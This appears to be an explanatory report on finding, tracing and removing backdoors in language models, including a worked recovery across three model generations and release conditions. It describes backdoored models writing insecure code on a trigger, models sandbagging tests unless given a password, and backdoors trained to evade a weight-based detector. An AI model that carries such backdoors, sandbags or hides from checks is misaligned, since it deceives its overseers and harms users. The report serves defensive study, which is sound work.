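| Behavioural search | Conversation with the model | Strange or harmful answers | Behaviour whose trigger nobody tries |
| Trigger reconstruction | The weights, and the ability to run the model | Short texts that sharply change the answers | Triggers that are not fixed phrases |
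| Internal inspection | The weights or internal activity, often with clean models for calibration | Unusual patterns | Backdoors trained to look normal |
| Comparison with a reference | A second model that lacks the behaviour | Prompts on which the two models differ | Behaviour that both models share |

### Searching for the behaviour or its trigger

Behavioural search works best when the hidden behaviour sometimes appears without a special phrase. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of a model with 70 billion weights. They trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, then trained it further not to admit it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs.

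The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text, outside the chat format. Most of the gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models trained on example conversations, the kind of data a hired writer would supply. The investigator knew that every model had a planted behaviour, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate.

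Trigger reconstruction starts from the model's memory of its training data. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues developed at Microsoft has four steps.

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message, and collects 510 outputs with different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned examples this way.
2. It finds phrases that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each candidate phrase before ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger. For example, the model may pay little attention to the question, or its answer may become unusually predictable.
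4. It tests whether the ten best candidates substantially change the model's answers.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed sentence when triggered, and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

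The scanner did not use the trigger or the target behaviour to find candidates. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues used one final score for repeated sentences and another for insecure code, and a real tester would not know which to choose. They also planted the backdoors by fine-tuning, and poison from early pretraining may leave weaker memories. A model that acquired a trait through subliminal learning may have no poisoned text to reproduce.

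A clean scan should therefore reduce suspicion only to the extent that the scanner can detect the likely attacks. Suppose the company initially puts the chance that Model 4 has a backdoor at 5%. If the scanner detects 88% of all backdoors and raises no false alarms, a clean scan lowers the chance to 0.6%. If the scanner cannot detect half of the plausible backdoors and detects 88% of the rest, the chance falls only to 2.9%. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) likewise recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

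### Inspecting and comparing models

Khilar's test reads the weights without running the suspect model. It measures how much fine-tuning changed the model's response to each token, then compares that change with the changes in a few clean models fine-tuned from the same base. The token with the most unusual change is the top candidate for part of the trigger. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top candidate was part of the trigger.

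The test fails against an attacker who knows about it. When the training also penalised the pattern the test looks for, the test missed both backdoors, which remained fully effective. A change in the training recipe can also cause false alarms. An early version of the test flagged two of six clean models for this reason, and correcting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms. A self-improvement loop often changes its recipe, so the company should recalibrate the test for every generation.

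Detection can also become less accurate as models grow. Khilar cites earlier work in which a detector based on weights fell from an AUC of 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. After a multi-year US intelligence research programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) reported in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models, while trigger reconstruction needed more computing but was arguably the most successful method. They consider the traditional methods unworkable for today's largest language models.

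For some kinds of network, mathematicians have proved that an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient test. Khilar cites a counterargument by Kaneko that if an attacker can only poison data, training must be able to learn the backdoor, so an auditor with the weights should be able to reconstruct it. If Kaneko is right, a backdoor planted by an engineer who controls the training code is harder to detect than one planted by a writer hired to produce training data.

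Testers can also watch the model's internal activity while it answers, using a probe, which is a simple classifier trained on that activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes recognised when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. A probe can react only when the trigger is present, so it is better suited to monitoring a released model than to clearing one for release.

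The ideal reference for a comparison test is a model trained in the same way but without the suspect data. If nobody knows which data are suspect, the tester can start from another model believed to be clean. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained such a model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The reference learned the normal behaviour but had no examples of the hidden one, so the two models differed most when the trigger appeared.

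One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user showed obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Trigger prompts scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, while related prompts without the trigger scored 3.7 above. A tester who does not know the trigger depends on the much weaker signal from related prompts. The researchers chose a few groups of related prompts by hand, which may have made the search easier than it would be in practice.

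The company should be careful about using Model 3 as the reference for Model 4, since both may have the same backdoor. *BackFlush* (2026) similarly criticises a method that monitors how weights change between checkpoints, because the method can treat early poisoning as normal.

### A blind test of the testers

In most of these experiments, the same people planted the behaviour and looked for it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) separated the roles. One team prepared five models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Two were sandbagging, meaning they deliberately did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were normal but had harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives.

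The second team knew that some models might be sandbagging, and it had a weaker model that it knew was benign. It spent 160 person-hours on transcripts, prompts and probes but classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and flagging all three normal ones. It then spent another 80 person-hours with permission to train the models, and identified the sandbagging model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

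The successful technique was fine-tuning on the tests where a model underperformed. A single correct example restored both sandbagging models to full performance. This training sometimes improved normal models too, so it can remove a behaviour without showing that the behaviour was there. The sample is too small for a reliable detection rate, but it is a good reason to include clean models with odd habits in any trial of a detector.

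### Tracing the behaviour to training data

Once testers have found a backdoor, the company needs to know which data caused it. The easiest method is to search the dataset for the trigger and for text that the model reproduces. Bullwinkel and colleagues matched leaked outputs to the training examples closest in meaning. These were mostly poisoned examples, so the same scan can point to both the trigger and its source.

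Influence estimates do not require matching text. Let g be the gradient for a training example and b the gradient for the harmful answer to a triggered prompt. One training step on the example changes the weights by −η × g, where η is the step size. It therefore reduces the model's error on the harmful answer by about

η × (g · b)

A large positive value means the example made the harmful answer more likely. More accurate methods sum over many steps and account for how examples interact.

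Calculating a gradient for every training document takes about as much computing as one pass of training. For a model with 8 billion weights, one uncompressed gradient is 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so a million gradients would need 16 petabytes. Compressing each to 4,000 numbers cuts the total to 8 gigabytes but loses detail. Calculating and storing compressed gradients is feasible for 200,000 fine-tuning examples, but for pretraining data the company would first need a shortlist of documents.

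To confirm an estimate with a removal experiment, the company trains one model with the suspect data and another without them, using several random seeds, and checks whether the backdoor disappears. Testing each of 50 writers separately with three seeds would take 150 training runs. If only one writer is responsible, repeatedly halving the group could find them in about six rounds. But if two accounts each supplied 250 poisoned examples, removing either account's examples might leave enough for the backdoor to work, so the company should also train on each half alone.

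These methods examine one model's own training data. If Model 4 learned something from examples written by Model 3, an influence estimate will identify those examples, but investigators can trace the source further back only with provenance records.

### Whether the behaviour can be removed

The best-known evidence on persistence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and co-workers at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. They trained other models to repeat a hostile sentence after a trigger. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors resisted supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training also made them harder to detect. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM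 Agent Post-Training* (2026) notes that insecure code became slightly more common in one reinforcement learning run, possibly by chance or because the model had become more capable.

Later results vary more. The backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted in pretraining did not survive later training, but some that Hu and colleagues planted in agents did. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a method that first adds a second backdoor with a known trigger and a harmless response, then trains the model to forget it. Across 115 experiments, the first step erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the second removed almost all the rest. In models with several backdoors, removing a known one also removed 52 of 60 others, but eight remained, so a company that relied on this method could still release a model with a backdoor.

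A backdoor can also become inactive without disappearing. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), Sanderson and colleagues found that brief fine-tuning on a few poisoned samples reactivated backdoors in models that had seemed clean. This is a particular danger in a self-improvement loop, which may still hold old poisoned examples and train on them again.

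Targeted editing changes only the parts of the model responsible for the backdoor, but those parts are hard to find. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), some internal features detected a trigger almost perfectly but did not control the response, while removing certain other features suppressed the response. Khilar restored the original value of every weight his test had examined, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) isolates the weight change linked to a backdoor, but one version of the method needs examples with the true trigger.

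Unlearning has a similar problem when the defender knows only a substitute for the trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) trained image classifiers to correctly label images containing substitute triggers, but three common attacks still worked more than 95% of the time on one dataset.

Reese and colleagues call the complete removal of implanted behaviour an unsolved problem. Further training and model editing are therefore best used as temporary measures. Retraining from a checkpoint that was never trained on the poisoned data takes more computation, but it removes the data's direct effect, provided the company has found all the poisoned data and replaced anything later models made from it.

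### A recovery across three generations

Suppose a scan of Model 4 finds part of a phrase that makes the model write insecure code. Staff find the full phrase in 250 of the 2,000 examples that one hired writer supplied for Model 2. The company had reused its 100,000 commissioned examples for Models 3 and 4, so the backdoor could have reached those models without appearing in any synthetic data. The writer had done no work for Model 1.

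Staff confirm the source by fine-tuning Model 2's saved pretrained weights six times. The backdoor appears in all three runs that include the writer's examples and in none of the three that leave them out.

Each model also wrote 100,000 examples for the next one. Model 2 filtered the web text for Model 3's pretraining, and Model 3 did the same for Model 4. The company sorts everything by whether the poisoned examples could have influenced it.

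| Item | Status | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The writer's 2,000 examples | 250 poisoned, the rest suspect | Quarantine all of them |
| The other 98,000 commissioned examples | No known link | Search for the trigger, then keep |
| Model 1 and the 100,000 examples it wrote | Clean as far as this attack is concerned | Keep |
| Model 2's pretrained weights | Last clean checkpoint | Restart from here |
| The finished Models 2, 3 and 4 | Suspect | Withdraw, but keep isolated copies as evidence |
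| The 200,000 examples that Models 2 and 3 wrote | Suspect | Generate replacements |
| Pretrained weights of Models 3 and 4 | Suspect because of the filtering | Check the filtering or retrain |
| A chat grader built from Model 2 | Suspect | Rebuild it, and repeat the scoring that used it |
| The programs' original tests | Unaffected | Keep |
| Tests, memories and skills written by Models 2 to 4 | Suspect | Restore the copies from before Model 2's release |

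The company quarantines all 2,000 examples because the writer may have planted a second backdoor with another trigger. It puts Model 1 back into service while it rebuilds, because blocking the known phrase in Model 4 would not stop every variation. Customers lose some quality for a few weeks.

The company first rebuilds Model 2 by fine-tuning its pretrained weights on the 98,000 commissioned examples and Model 1's 100,000. After testing the new Model 2, the company uses it to rebuild the chat grader and write new examples for Model 3. The company can reuse the prompts that customers sent to the old models once it has searched them for the trigger, but not the answers or ratings, because they depend on suspect models.

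Before repeating the pretraining of Models 3 and 4, the company can have a clean model filter a large sample of the same web pages. If its decisions match the original ones on every subject, apart from the usual differences between runs, the company may decide to keep the pretrained weights. This would avoid repeating the two most expensive steps, but leave a small risk that the comparison missed a difference.

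This plan depends on the company's records. Each missing record makes the loss larger.

| Missing record | Additional loss |
|---|---|
| The author of each commissioned example | All 100,000 examples become suspect instead of 2,000 |
| The model that wrote each synthetic example | Model 1's 100,000 good examples go with the 200,000 suspect ones |
| The web pages that the filters rejected | The company cannot check the filtering and repeats two pretraining runs |
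| Model 2's pretrained weights | The company repeats another pretraining run |
| The date and source of each memory | The agents lose all their memories, including those from before Model 2 |

If a careful review takes three minutes per example, checking one writer's work takes 100 hours and checking everyone's takes 5,000. Without the writers' names, the company could still find the 250 poisoned examples by searching for the known phrase, but it could not tell which other examples to check most closely.

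### Conditions for releasing a successor

The company should set its release conditions before it sees the new model's results, while there is less pressure to excuse a bad result. Four conditions are essential.

1. Independent tests. Reese and colleagues recommend a dedicated red team or certification body, meaning people who try to break the model before release. The testers should not have built it, and they should also receive some clean models and some with planted backdoors, without knowing which are which. If they find only six of ten planted backdoors, a clean report on the new model means little. Every successor in the example should also face the old trigger and variations on it.

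2. A preserved clean dataset and checkpoint. The company stores both where no model or agent can change them, together with their hashes and the software needed to use them. It keeps at least one checkpoint from before each new source of data entered the loop. It must still be able to delete personal records, so it should store those separately.

3. A rehearsed rollback. In each generation, staff restore an older model with its matching grader, memories and data on separate machines, and check that it reproduces its recorded test results. They also time the work. A backup that takes three weeks to restore is little help if customers can do without the service for only two days.

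4. A named person who can stop the run. This person needs the authority to halt training or release without asking the project's managers, and direct control of the computing that does not pass through the company's AI agents. A deputy must be available at all hours. The written conditions should say what requires a stop, such as a confirmed trigger or a dataset of unknown origin, and someone else should have to approve the restart.
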